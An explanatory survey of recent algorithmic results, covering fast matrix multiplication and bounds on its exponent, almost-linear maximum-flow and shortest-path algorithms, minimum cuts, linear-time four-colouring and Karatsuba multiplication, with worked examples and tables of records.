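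An attack on RSA needn't involve factoring. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes a method that reduces the work for a 2,048-bit key from 2^112 operations to 2^90. The method applies only to RSA without padding, the extra data that most systems add to a message before encrypting it. The attacker must also first get the key holder's system to process billions of numbers that the attacker has chosen.

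In late November, rumours spread that an AI company had found a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces the rumours partly to a comment by Aaronson, who said he didn't know how much credence to give them and later struck the comment out. The paper Anthropic released on 30 November was about newer encryption standards, not RSA. A company with such an algorithm could prove it without revealing the method by publishing the factors of RSA-2048, which anyone could check with a single multiplication. As of 1 December, no one had published them.

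## Matrix multiplication

The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices combines each row of the first with each column of the second. Each of the n² entries in the product takes n multiplications, so the total is n³. Matrix multiplication takes up much of the computing time in computer graphics, scientific simulation and neural networks.

### Strassen's seven products

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Let the first matrix have rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second (e, f) and (g, h). The table shows the seven products, with an example in which the letters a to h stand for 1 to 8:

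| Product | Example |
|---|---|
| m₁ = (a + d)(e + h) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| m₂ = (c + d)e | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| m₃ = a(f − h) | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| m₄ = d(g − e) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| m₅ = (a + b)h | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| m₆ = (c − a)(e + f) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| m₇ = (b − d)(g + h) | (−2) × 15 = −30 |

The top row of the answer is m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ = 19 and m₃ + m₅ = 22. The bottom row is m₂ + m₄ = 43 and m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ = 50.

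The method needs 18 additions and subtractions, compared with four for the school method, so it isn't worth using when the entries are single numbers. But its formulas don't require swapping the order of factors, so they also work when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix. Multiplying large blocks takes much longer than adding them, and applying the method again speeds up each of the seven block multiplications.

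The total number of operations in Strassen's method, T(n), satisfies T(n) = 7T(n/2) + 18(n/2)². Reducing the blocks to single numbers takes log₂ n rounds of halving, which leaves 7^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807, multiplications. With additions included, T(n) is exactly 7n^(log₂ 7) − 6n² when n is a power of 2, so the additions change only the constant factor. For 1,024 rows, Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives 282,475,249 multiplications for Strassen's method and 1,073,741,824 for the school method.

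### Tensor rank

Other methods of this kind also perform r multiplications, each of a combination of entries from the first matrix by a combination from the second, and then add up multiples of the results. The smallest possible r is the tensor rank of the problem. The tensor is a three-dimensional table that records which pairs of entries contribute to which output. For 2-by-2 matrices it has 64 cells, eight of which contain a 1. Each multiplication contributes a table with a simple pattern, and these r tables must add up to the full one. Shmuel Winograd proved in 1971 that the smallest r for 2-by-2 matrices is seven.

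A method that multiplies v-by-v matrices with r products gives the exponent log_v r when applied to blocks. The lowest exponent such methods can approach is called ω. A method for 3-by-3 blocks would have to use at most 21 products to beat Strassen, but the best known one uses 23. In Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT says that even the 3-by-3 case is not fully solved.

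Researchers made more progress by relaxing the rules. In 1979 Dario Bini and three co-authors allowed small errors. Suppose you need the five sums x₀y₁ + x₁y₀, x₀y₂ + x₂y₀ and so on up to x₀y₅ + x₅y₀. Computing them separately takes ten multiplications. But for any small number λ,

(x₀ + λxᵢ)(y₀ + λyᵢ) − x₀y₀ = λ(x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀) + λ²xᵢyᵢ.

Dividing by λ gives the required sum with an error proportional to λ. All five sums use the same x₀y₀, so six multiplications are enough. Combining the results for several values of λ removes the error, and the extra operations don't affect ω.

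In 1981 Arnold Schönhage showed that methods for computing several unrelated matrix products together also give upper bounds on ω. One of his examples multiplies a column of four numbers by a row of four, and an unrelated row of nine by a column of nine. These products take 16 and 9 multiplications when computed separately, but only 17 in total when computed together, if arbitrarily small errors are allowed. Li (2026) calls this example very surprising in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*. The example alone gives ω < 2.55.

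### The laser method

The five sums above contain two small matrix products. One consists of the terms x₀yᵢ and the other of the terms xᵢy₀. Schönhage's result doesn't apply, because the two products are added together in the same five outputs. Strassen's laser method, from 1986, extracts unrelated products from such a mixture:

1. Nest the problem inside itself N times, and combine the result with two versions in which the inputs and outputs have exchanged roles. The combined problem takes about 6^(3N) multiplications. It consists of 8^N overlapping block products, each worth about as much as multiplying two matrices with 5^N rows.
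2. Label each block product with three numbers i, j and k between 1 and 2^N. Scale the data by powers of λ so that each block product gets the factor λ^((i + j + k − s)²), for some fixed s.
3. Let λ shrink to zero, so that only the block products with i + j + k = s survive. Any two of the labels determine the third, so no two survivors share any data.

About 4^N block products survive. Therefore 4^N · 5^(Nω) can't be much more than 6^(3N), which gives ω ≤ log₅(216/4), or about 2.479.

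The method discards almost all of the 8^N block products. In 1990 Don Coppersmith and Winograd published a more flexible version with a better starting problem, which lowered the bound to 2.3755. For the next 36 years, every record came from finer ways of choosing which block products to keep.

### The records for ω

Zadeh (2026), in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*, lists the main records up to his own. The last two rows are from OpenAI:

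| Year | Authors | Upper bound on ω | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.8074 | Seven products for 2-by-2 blocks |
| 1978 | Pan | 2.796 | Larger blocks |
| 1979 | Bini and three co-authors | 2.7799 | Vanishing errors |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 | Several unrelated products |
| 1982 | Romani | 2.517 | Several unrelated products |
| 1982 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.4956 | Several unrelated products |
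| 1986 | Strassen | 2.479 | Laser method |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.375477 | Laser method |
| 2010 | Stothers | 2.37369 | Laser method |
| 2012 | Vassilevska Williams | 2.3729 | Laser method |
| 2014 | Le Gall | 2.3728639 | Laser method |
| 2021 | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | 2.3728596 | Laser method |
| 2023 | Duan, Wu and Zhou | 2.371866 | Laser method |
| 2024 | Vassilevska Williams and three co-authors | 2.371552 | Laser method |
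| 2025 | Alman and five co-authors | 2.371339 | Laser method |
| August 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | 2.371177 | Laser method |
| October 2026 | Zadeh | 2.37115924 | Laser method |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.258 | New separation method |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 | The same, with polynomials |

All the progress from 1990 to August 2026 would reduce the work for matrices with 10,000 rows by only about 4%, ignoring constant factors.

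By 2025, applying the laser method had become a numerical optimization problem. Any set of parameters that satisfies certain constraints proves an upper bound on ω, and better parameters prove a lower one. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) increased the number of parameters from about 25,000 to nearly 7 million and adjusted them with techniques from neural network training. This lowered the bound by 0.000097. They then improved the optimization program itself with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. This brought the total reduction to 0.000162. To rule out rounding errors, they converted the final parameters to fractions and checked the constraints exactly.

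Zadeh found slightly better parameters and checked them similarly with his own verifier. His paper is dated 6 October, the day OpenAI released its bound of 9/4.

### From polynomials to 9/4

OpenAI's proof is 13 pages long, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) reports that Lean has checked it for complex numbers. Specialists have also worked through it. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) give versions of it that work in every number system with division. So this upper bound is much better checked than the matching lower bound.

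The proof starts from the fact that polynomials are cheap to multiply. If they have a and b coefficients, their product has only a + b − 1, so you can evaluate both at a + b − 1 points, multiply the values, and work out the product from those. Take f = f₀ + f₁z and g = p + εq₀z + εq₁z² + rz³, where ε is a very small number. Five multiplications are enough to find all five coefficients of fg:

| Power of z | Coefficient of fg |
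|---|---|
| 1 | f₀p |
| z | f₁p + εf₀q₀ |
| z² | ε(f₁q₀ + f₀q₁) |
| z³ | f₀r + εf₁q₁ |
| z⁴ | f₁r |

As ε shrinks to zero, the first two rows give the column (f₀, f₁) multiplied by p, and the last two give the same column multiplied by r. Dividing the middle row by ε gives f₁q₀ + f₀q₁, a row times a column. Computing these three small matrix products separately would take six multiplications.

All three products use the same f, but the final algorithm needs products that share nothing. The laser method would discard most of them to remove the overlap. The new method keeps them all and at most about doubles the number of multiplications, which does not affect the exponent as the construction grows. Li considers this separation step the most important part of the result. Applying it to Strassen's starting problem from 1986 immediately lowers his bound from 2.479 to 2.322.

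OpenAI's proof shows that fast algorithms exist without constructing one. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives an explicit algorithm, which packs c + 2 polynomial products into c slightly longer ones and repeats this many times. It achieves any exponent above

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

This is 2.367 for c = 10, which is better than every record before October, and 2.261 for c = 100. As c grows, it approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

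Amanov and colleagues also apply the method to rectangular matrices, showing that multiplying an n²-by-n matrix by an n-by-n² matrix takes only about n⁴ operations, roughly the time needed to write down the answer. Together with the new bound on ω, this result lowers the bound for linear programming from about n^2.37 to about n^2.25. The new bound on ω alone would lower it only to about n^2.34.

### Barriers to the methods

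In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that a broad generalization of the laser method, applied to the Coppersmith-Winograd starting problems, can't give a bound on ω below 2.3078. *Limits on Matrix Multiplication* (2018) discusses a later paper in which Josh Alman and Vassilevska Williams proved that a wider range of methods can't reach ω = 2 from the same starting problems or many similar ones.

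These theorems limit the methods, not how fast matrix multiplication can be. OpenAI's bound of 2.258 used one of the Coppersmith-Winograd problems, and went below 2.3078 because it didn't discard the overlapping products. Journalists sometimes drew stronger conclusions. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described that year's record as the end of the line for the laser method. Refinements of the method have since lowered the bound several times, though by less than 0.002 in total.

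The new method has a barrier too. Amanov and colleagues prove that no combination of the steps in their proof can give an exponent below 9/4. If OpenAI's November lower bound is correct, no other method can either, at least for arithmetic circuits.

### Lower bounds

As Alman and Vassilevska Williams note, ω is at least 2 because any algorithm must output n² entries. Before November 2026, nobody had proved that ω is greater than 2. In 2001 Markus Bläser proved that arithmetic circuits need about 2.5n² multiplications or divisions. For methods of Strassen's type, the best bound was about 3n². In 2002 Ran Raz proved that circuits need on the order of n² log n operations if they multiply only by constants of limited size. Strassen's formulas meet this restriction because their only constants are 1 and −1.

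For matrices with 10,000 rows, OpenAI's claimed lower bound of n^2.25/2 is 500 million multiplications or divisions, compared with 250 million for Bläser's bound. Bläser's bound is larger below about 625 rows, but the new bound matters because it grows faster.

According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц*, the proof works by contradiction. If ω were less than 9/4, circuits that check several separate lists for repeated elements could be made smaller than a known lower bound allows.

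The Lean proof's restriction to circuits without division may not matter much. Strassen proved in 1973 that division doesn't reduce the number of multiplications needed for problems of this type, as long as the number system is infinite.

### Computer searches for small matrices

Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 7² = 49 products. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor searched for better methods by treating the problem as a game. The game starts with the three-dimensional table for the multiplication, and each move subtracts the simple table for one product, with the goal of reaching all zeros in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor searched sizes up to 5-by-5, using only whole-number coefficients from −2 to 2.

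AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices using 47 products, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor improved several rectangular cases, such as reducing the number of products for a 4-by-5 matrix times a 5-by-5 matrix from 80 to 76.

In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of real or complex numbers with 48 products. It did this by improving a program that searches for such methods. The program starts with random coefficients, adjusts them until the simple tables almost add up to the right one, and then rounds the coefficients to whole or half numbers. Anyone can check the result exactly by expanding the formulas. AlphaEvolve's method uses complex coefficients, but other researchers soon found a version without them. Of the 54 matrix sizes AlphaEvolve tried, it beat the best known method for 14, matched it for 38 and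 fell short for two.

Abraham Waksman published a method with 46 multiplications in 1970, but it relies on xy being equal to yx, which is true of numbers but not of matrix blocks, so it can't be applied repeatedly. The 48-product method can be applied repeatedly, and this gives an exponent of 2.792, which would have been a record in 1978. Exact checking proves that 48 products are enough, but nobody has proved that 47 are too few.

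### Why libraries use the cubic method

Most numerical software still uses the schoolbook method, carefully arranged for the hardware. One level of Strassen's method reduces the total number of arithmetic operations for matrices with about 16 or more rows. But each level reduces the number of multiplications by at most one eighth, so even three levels save only 33%, and other overhead can easily outweigh that.

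One drawback of Strassen's method is the time it spends moving data. The school method can load a small block into fast memory and use each number many times, while Strassen's extra additions use each number only once or twice. Suppose a chip performs 100 operations in the time it takes to move one number to or from main memory. One level of Strassen's method saves n³/4 operations, but it adds 18 pairs of blocks, each with n²/4 entries. Each addition reads two blocks and writes one, so the 18 additions move 13.5n² numbers, which takes as long as 1,350n² operations. Strassen's method then breaks even at about 5,400 rows. On AI chips, the number of operations performed in the time it takes to move one number can be several times higher, and the break-even size grows with it. Good implementations reduce the data movement by combining the additions with the multiplications.

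Chips also have special circuits that multiply small blocks by the school method, and the additions don't benefit from these.

Rounding errors are another problem. In the 2-by-2 example, let a and e be 10 billion and all the other entries 1. The bottom right entry should be 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, which is what the school method gives. Strassen's method computes it as m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆, where m₁ and m₆ are about 10^20 and −10^20. Standard 64-bit arithmetic stores numbers of that size only to the nearest multiple of 16,384, and the result is 0. This error is tiny compared with the answer's largest entry, about 10^20, but some applications need the small entries to be accurate too. Each extra level of Strassen's method roughly triples the proven limit on the error. Programs that calculate exactly, such as computer algebra systems, avoid this problem and use Strassen's method more often.

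The algorithms with lower exponents are not practical. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic" because its constant factors are enormous, and the laser method also has an advantage only for huge matrices. According to a summary of the October results in thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, nobody has yet found a case where the 9/4 method is faster in practice.

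## Maximum flow, shortest paths and other graph problems since 2020

A graph consists of points (vertices) and the connections between them (edges), such as junctions and the roads that join them. The number of vertices is written n, and the number of edges m. Each edge may also have a number, such as a length or a capacity.

For most graph problems, any algorithm needs at least about m steps on a graph with m edges, because it has to read the input. For example, if m pipes run directly from one tank to another, the largest possible flow is the sum of their capacities, and an algorithm that skips a pipe can't compute that sum. Nobody has proved a higher lower bound for the main problems below on general-purpose computers. Since 2020, researchers have found algorithms for several of them that are so fast that no later algorithm could improve the exponent of m. Specialists call a running time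 nearly linear if it is m times a power of log m, and almost linear if it is m^(1+o(1)), which is slightly weaker.

### Maximum flow

The maximum flow problem is to send as much as possible from a source to a sink through edges with limited capacities. In 1956 Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson published a method that repeatedly finds a path with spare capacity and sends as much along it as will fit. A path may also run backwards along an edge that already carries flow, which cancels some of that flow.

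Suppose a network has edges of capacity 1,000 from the source s to a and b, and from a and b to the sink t, plus an edge of capacity 1 from a to b. The paths s–a–t and s–b–t carry 1,000 units each, and no flow can be larger because the edges out of s have a total capacity of 2,000. But the method might start with s–a–b–t, which carries one unit, then use s–b–a–t, which carries another and cancels the unit on the middle edge. If it keeps alternating between these two paths, it takes 2,000 rounds to reach the maximum. Always choosing a path with the fewest edges avoids this problem.

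In the more general minimum-cost flow problem, each edge also has a cost per unit, and the task is to send a given amount as cheaply as possible. The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Its last column is for 100,000 vertices, a million edges and capacities up to U = 1,000:

| Year | Authors | Problem | Steps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Dantzig | Maximum flow | mn²U | 10^19 |
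| 1956 | Ford and Fulkerson | Maximum flow | mnU | 10^14 |
| 1987 | Goldberg and Tarjan | Minimum-cost flow | mn | 10^11 |
| 1998 | Goldberg and Rao | Maximum flow | m · min(m^(1/2), n^(2/3)) | 10^9 |
| 2008 | Daitch and Spielman | Minimum-cost flow | m^1.5 | 10^9 |
| 2021 | van den Brand and six co-authors | Minimum-cost flow | m + n^1.5 | 3 × 10^7 |
| 2022 | Chen and colleagues | Minimum-cost flow | m^(1+o(1)) | 10^6 times an unknown factor |

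*Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (Chen, Kyng and colleagues, 2022) traces most of this history and presents the algorithm in the last row.

### How the almost-linear algorithm works

A maximum flow problem becomes a minimum-cost problem if you add an edge from the sink back to the source with a cost of −1, so that each unit that goes round the loop earns 1. The algorithm then uses an interior-point method, like those for linear programming:

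1. Start with a flow that is strictly between zero and the capacity on every edge.
2. Score the flow with the potential 20m · ln(cost − C\*) + Σ[(u − f)^(−γ) + f^(−γ)]. Here C\* is the optimal cost, which a binary search can find, u and f are the capacity and flow of an edge, and γ is a small positive number. The first term falls as the cost approaches C\*, and the sum rises as any edge approaches one of its limits.
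3. Give each edge a gradient, the change in the potential per unit of extra flow, and a length, which is large if the edge is near a limit.
4. Find a cycle whose total gradient is as negative as possible relative to its total length, and push a little flow around it. Every vertex still sends out as much as it receives.
5. Repeat until the cost is very close to C\*, then round the flow to whole numbers.

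Each round lowers the potential by at least 1/m^(o(1)), so m^(1+o(1)) rounds are enough. Daitch and Spielman's method needs only about √m rounds, but each one takes about m steps, which gives m^1.5 in total. The new algorithm has far more rounds, so to finish in m^(1+o(1)) steps it can take only m^(o(1)) steps per round, which is too few to read the whole graph.

To find good cycles quickly, the algorithm uses spanning trees, which connect all the vertices without forming any cycles. Adding one more edge to a spanning tree creates exactly one cycle, made up of that edge and the detour through the tree between its endpoints. Suppose the best cycle in the graph has gradient −12 and length 4, a ratio of −3, and contains three edges that aren't in the tree. The three cycles that those edges create add up to the best cycle, because their other parts cancel out, so their gradients add up to −12.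 If their lengths add up to 20, at least one of them must have a ratio of −12/20 = −0.6 or better. This approximation is good enough if the detours are short, and there are trees in which they are short on average.

Each round noticeably changes the gradients and lengths of only m^(o(1)) edges on average, so a data structure can repair the affected parts of the tree instead of building a new one, which would take too long. It keeps a series of smaller and smaller graphs. It makes each graph from the previous one by merging groups of vertices that a piece of tree connects, then removing most of the edges but keeping a short detour for each removed edge. If this destroys all the good cycles, some removed edge forms a good cycle with its detour.

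### Later versions and the remaining factor

The 2022 algorithm makes random choices, which complicates the proof. Randomized data structures usually work only if the input doesn't depend on their earlier answers, but here each cycle changes the gradients and lengths for the next round. *A Deterministic Almost-Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum-Cost Flow* (van den Brand and seven co-authors, 2023) removed the randomness. *A Simpler and Faster Min-Cost Flow Solver via Min-Ratio Cycles* (Kyng, Meierhans and colleagues, 2026) says this made the algorithm even more complicated, and instead extracts the cycles directly from an existing data structure for distances, which is simpler and faster.

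*Maximum Flow Without the Outer IPM* (Li and Wice, August 2026) replaces the interior-point method altogether. The algorithm gives each vertex a height. An edge that runs downhill or level carries its full capacity c, and an edge that climbs by h carries 1/(h + 1/c). The algorithm adjusts the heights until, for every group of vertices, the flow out is at most twice the flow in. It can then extract a fixed fraction of the maximum flow, and repeating this about log m times finds the rest. The algorithm still relies on a complex data structure from 2024.

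Kyng and colleagues give the factor hidden in m^(1+o(1)) as e^(O((log m)^(20/21) · log log m)), which is much larger than a few logarithms. If the constant in the O were 1, the factor would be about 80 trillion for a million edges, and the bound would fall below m^1.5 only when the number of edges had about 10^49 digits. The algorithm may be faster than its proven bound, but the bound is useless as a guarantee at any realistic size. *Multiplicative Weights for Mixed Block Constraints and Maximum Multicommodity Flow* (2026) notes that a nearly linear algorithm exists for planar graphs (those that can be drawn without crossing edges) and treats the general case as open.

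### Flow algorithms in practice

*Partial Implementation of Max Flow and Min Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (Kavi, 2024) describes code for several parts of the 2022 algorithm, with placeholders for the others. Schätzle, Meierhans and colleagues (2026) describe the first practical implementation in *A Practical Combinatorial Interior Point Method for Minimum-Cost Flow*. They consider a faithful version hopeless, so they replaced the collection of trees with a single shortest-path tree that the program repairs as it runs. Their version loses the proven running time but still pushes flow around good cycles.

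They compared their program with two solvers from LEMON, an open-source library, on 12 families of test networks. Because their code isn't heavily optimized, they looked mainly at how quickly the running time grew with the number of edges, m. Their program's running time grew about as slowly as the better LEMON solver's on five families and more slowly on two. On wide grids, their time grew like m^1.04 and LEMON's like m^1.48, so with ten times as many edges, their program would take about 11 times as long and LEMON's about 30 times as long.

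On two other families, their program scaled worse than LEMON, with an exponent of about 1.4 against 1.2 to 1.3, and on two instances it returned a suboptimal flow. They ran each test only once and chose the numerical precision with hindsight. The results suggest the new approach could become useful for some large networks, but LEMON is still the safer choice for most.

### Shortest paths with negative lengths

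The single-source shortest path problem is to find the distance from one vertex to every other vertex. If no edge has negative length, Dijkstra's algorithm, published in 1959, solves it in near-linear time. It repeatedly takes the closest unfinished vertex, marks its distance as final, and checks whether the edges leaving it give shorter routes to other vertices.

Edge lengths can be negative if, for example, they represent the energy an electric car uses, because the car recovers energy on a downhill road. Suppose the edge from A to B has length 2, A to C has length 3 and C to B has length −2. Starting from A, Dijkstra's algorithm fixes B's distance at 2 before it checks the route through C, which has length 1. The Bellman-Ford method, from the 1950s, handles such cases by checking every edge for a shortcut in up to n − 1 rounds, which takes about mn steps.

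In 1989 Gabow and Tarjan showed how to find shortest paths in m√n · log W steps, ignoring smaller factors, when lengths are whole numbers of at least −W. *Negative-Weight Single-Source Shortest Paths in Near-linear Time* (Bernstein, Nanongkai and Wulff-Nilsen, 2022) gives an algorithm that takes on the order of m · (log n)^8 · log W steps. The flow algorithm of Chen and colleagues also solves the problem, in almost-linear time, but Bernstein and colleagues use much simpler tools.

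Their method gives each vertex a price p and changes the length of every edge from u to v by adding p(u) − p(v). All routes between the same two points change by the same amount, so the shortest one stays the shortest. In the example, a price of −2 for B and 0 for the others changes the three lengths to 4, 3 and 0, and Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the right route. The difficulty is finding prices that remove all the negative lengths. The algorithm does this in about log W rounds, each of which roughly halves the most negative length:

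1. Remove a few edges at random, so that the graph splits into clusters in which every vertex can reach every other by a short route.
2. Find prices within each cluster by the same method. A shortest path there can't use many negative edges, because a short route back would turn it into a cycle of negative length. (If such a cycle exists, going round it again always lowers the cost, so there is no shortest path.)
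3. Adjust the prices for the edges between clusters. These never lead back to an earlier cluster, so this is easy.
4. Put the removed edges back and correct the prices by alternating Dijkstra's algorithm with Bellman-Ford steps. A shortest path contains few removed edges on average, so this doesn't take many repetitions.

The factor of (log₂ n)^8 in the new bound is about 25 billion for a graph with a million vertices. Bellman-Ford's corresponding factor is a million, so with constants of 1 the new bound would be much worse. *Negative-Weight Single-Source Shortest Paths in Near-Linear Time: Now Faster!* (2023) removes several of the logarithms. *Algorithm Engineering of SSSP With Negative Edge Weights* (2025) says the new methods give hope of practical near-linear algorithms.

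Real-valued lengths are harder, because there is no smallest unit at which the halving can stop. In 2024 Jeremy Fineman found an algorithm that takes about m·n^(8/9) steps. *An n^(2+o(1)) Time Algorithm for Single-Source Negative Weight Shortest Paths* (2026) gives one that is almost linear for graphs with about n² edges. Fineman's bound is better for sparse graphs, which have only a few edges per vertex, but it is still far above linear, so a faster algorithm may be possible.

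### The sorting barrier

With a suitable data structure, Dijkstra's algorithm takes on the order of m + n log n steps. For decades researchers generally believed that no algorithm limited to adding and comparing lengths could do better on sparse graphs. Dijkstra's algorithm finishes the vertices in order of distance. On a star graph with the source in the centre, this amounts to sorting the edge lengths, which takes n log n comparisons. In 2024 Haeupler and four co-authors proved that Dijkstra's algorithm is optimal if the output must include the order of the vertices by distance.

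But the problem only requires the distances. Gholami and Hajiaghayi (2026) point out in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* that finding the distances in a star only requires reading the edges. In 1999, Mikkel Thorup found a linear-time word-RAM algorithm for undirected graphs (whose edges work in both directions) with whole-number lengths. The first algorithm to avoid the sorting barrier using only additions and comparisons came in 2023, also for undirected graphs. Duan, Mao and colleagues (2025) extended this result to directed graphs in *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths*.

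Dijkstra's algorithm is slow when it has to keep a large frontier in order. The frontier contains the vertices that the search has reached but not yet finished. The 2025 algorithm reduces the number of frontier vertices that need ordering:

1. Choose a distance limit, and run k rounds of Bellman-Ford from the frontier. This finishes every vertex within the limit whose shortest path passes through fewer than k vertices after leaving the frontier.
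2. If a vertex is still unfinished, its path starts from a frontier vertex that leads to at least k vertices. Keep only these frontier vertices, which the paper calls pivots. They make up at most 1/k of the vertices within the limit.
3. Separate the nearest pivots from the rest without sorting them fully, and solve the smaller problem that starts from them in the same way. Then continue with the next nearest.

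With k about (log n)^(1/3), there are about (log n)^(1/3) levels of smaller problems. Bellman-Ford takes about k steps per vertex at each level, and the partial sorting adds a similar amount, so the total is about (log n)^(2/3) steps per vertex.

Several faster algorithms followed in 2026. Duan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *A Faster Directed Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm*, find pivots more cheaply by connecting nearby frontier vertices into small trees and tracking only the closest vertex in each. Grishin and Zabokritskiy (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Directed SSSP in Sparse and Intermediate-Density Graphs*, reduce a smaller factor in that bound. For undirected graphs, Kadria and Roditty published *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (2026) in September, and Gholami and Hajiaghayi claimed a much larger improvement in November. The last column gives the steps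 per vertex for a sparse graph with a million vertices, if all constants are 1 and logarithms are to base 2:

| Date | Authors | Graphs | Steps per vertex | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Dijkstra's algorithm with Fredman and Tarjan's data structure | Directed | log n | 20 |
| 2023 | Duan and three co-authors | Undirected | (log n · log log n)^(1/2) | 9.3 |
| April 2025 | Duan and four co-authors | Directed | (log n)^(2/3) | 7.4 |
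| February 2026 | Duan and three co-authors | Directed | (log n · log log n)^(1/2) | 9.3 |
| September 2026 | Kadria and Roditty | Undirected | (log n)^(1/2) · (log log n · log log log n)^(1/4) | 7.8 |
| November 2026 | Grishin and Zabokritskiy | Directed | (log n)^(1/2) · (log log n)^(1/4) | 6.4 |
| November 2026 | Gholami and Hajiaghayi | Undirected | log log log n | 2.1 |

The February 2026 bound is lower than the 2025 bound only for graphs with more than about 10^295 vertices. The two November papers are preprints that other specialists have had little time to check.

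Since reading the input takes at least one step per vertex, these figures leave little room for improvement in theory. On directed graphs of this size, an algorithm could be at most about six times faster, if constants are ignored. In practice the constants matter more. Castro, Clementino and de Freitas (2025), in *Implementation and Experimental Analysis of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm*, tested the 2025 algorithm on random graphs, grids and US road networks. Dijkstra's algorithm was three to four times as fast in every test, and they estimate that their main version would need far more than 10^67 vertices to overtake it. *An Empirical Evaluation of BMSSP and Dijkstra's Algorithm for the Lightning Network* (2025) compared the two on a Bitcoin payment network and also found that Dijkstra's algorithm performed better, partly because the new one makes so many recursive calls.

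### Minimum cuts and map colouring

A minimum cut is a set of edges with the smallest total weight whose removal splits an undirected graph in two. In 1996 David Karger published a randomized algorithm that takes on the order of m(log n)³ steps on a graph with n vertices and m edges. It builds a small collection of spanning trees and checks only the cuts that contain one or two edges of some tree, which with high probability include a minimum cut. *Deterministic Near-Linear Time Minimum Cut in Weighted Graphs* (2024) presents the first nearly linear algorithm that handles weighted graphs without randomness. Jason Li had found a slower, almost-linear one in 2021.

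A graph with 1,000 vertices has 499,500 pairs of vertices, but Gomory and Hu showed in 1961 that a single tree with 999 edges can store a minimum cut for every pair. The weight of the minimum cut between two vertices is the smallest edge weight on the path between them in the tree. Gomory and Hu built the tree with n − 1 maximum flow computations. Abboud, Kyng and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Almost-Linear-Time Gomory-Hu Trees*, build it without random choices in m^(1+o(1)) steps, which is about the same as the best bound for a single maximum flow. No similarly fast method is known for distances between all pairs, and the all-pairs hypothesis implies that none exists.

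Researchers have completely closed the gap for the problem of colouring planar graphs with four colours. The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, or equivalently to colour the vertices of any planar graph so that adjacent vertices differ. A 1997 algorithm finds such a colouring in about n² steps for a graph with n vertices. It repeatedly finds a small pattern that it can simplify, colours the smaller graph, and extends the colouring. Each simplification takes linear time, and there may be about n of them.

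In *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) proved that a large planar graph always contains many reducible configurations, patterns that a coloring algorithm can simplify, that don't touch each other. Their algorithm simplifies all of these at once, which shrinks the graph by a constant factor each round, so coloring a graph with n vertices takes on the order of n log n steps. In October, *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time* (2026) removed the logarithm with a new data structure. A planar graph has fewer than 3n edges, so the new running time matches the time needed to read the input, up to a constant factor.

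## Problems that turned out easier than experts believed

Around 1956 Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers always takes on the order of n² steps, as long multiplication does. According to The Conversation's *We've found a quicker way to multiply really big numbers*, he reasoned that people had been multiplying for thousands of years and would surely have found any shortcut. He was usually strict about such claims. According to *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022), he rejected Sergey Yablonsky's supposed proof that one problem required exhaustive search, because it covered only one type of algorithm. In 1960 Kolmogorov presented his conjecture at a seminar in Moscow, and within a week Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, had refuted it.

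### Multiplying with three products instead of four

Long multiplication of 32 by 41 takes four products of single digits. Karatsuba's method takes three:

1. Multiply the tens digits: 3 × 4 = 12.
2. Multiply the units digits: 2 × 1 = 2.
3. Add the digits of each number and multiply the sums: (3 + 2) × (4 + 1) = 25.
4. Subtract the first two products from the third: 25 − 12 − 2 = 11. This equals 3 × 1 + 2 × 4, which long multiplication computes as two separate products.
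5. The answer is 12 hundreds, 11 tens and 2 units, or 1,312.

For longer numbers, the method splits each number in half, treats the halves as digits, and applies the same trick to each of the three smaller multiplications. Doubling the length therefore triples the work instead of quadrupling it, so multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n^(log₂ 3), or n^1.585, steps. For 1,024 digits, that is about 59,000 single-digit products instead of about a million. Karatsuba and Ofman (1962) published the method in *Multiplication of many-digital numbers by automatic computers*, a two-page paper that Kolmogorov presented to the journal.

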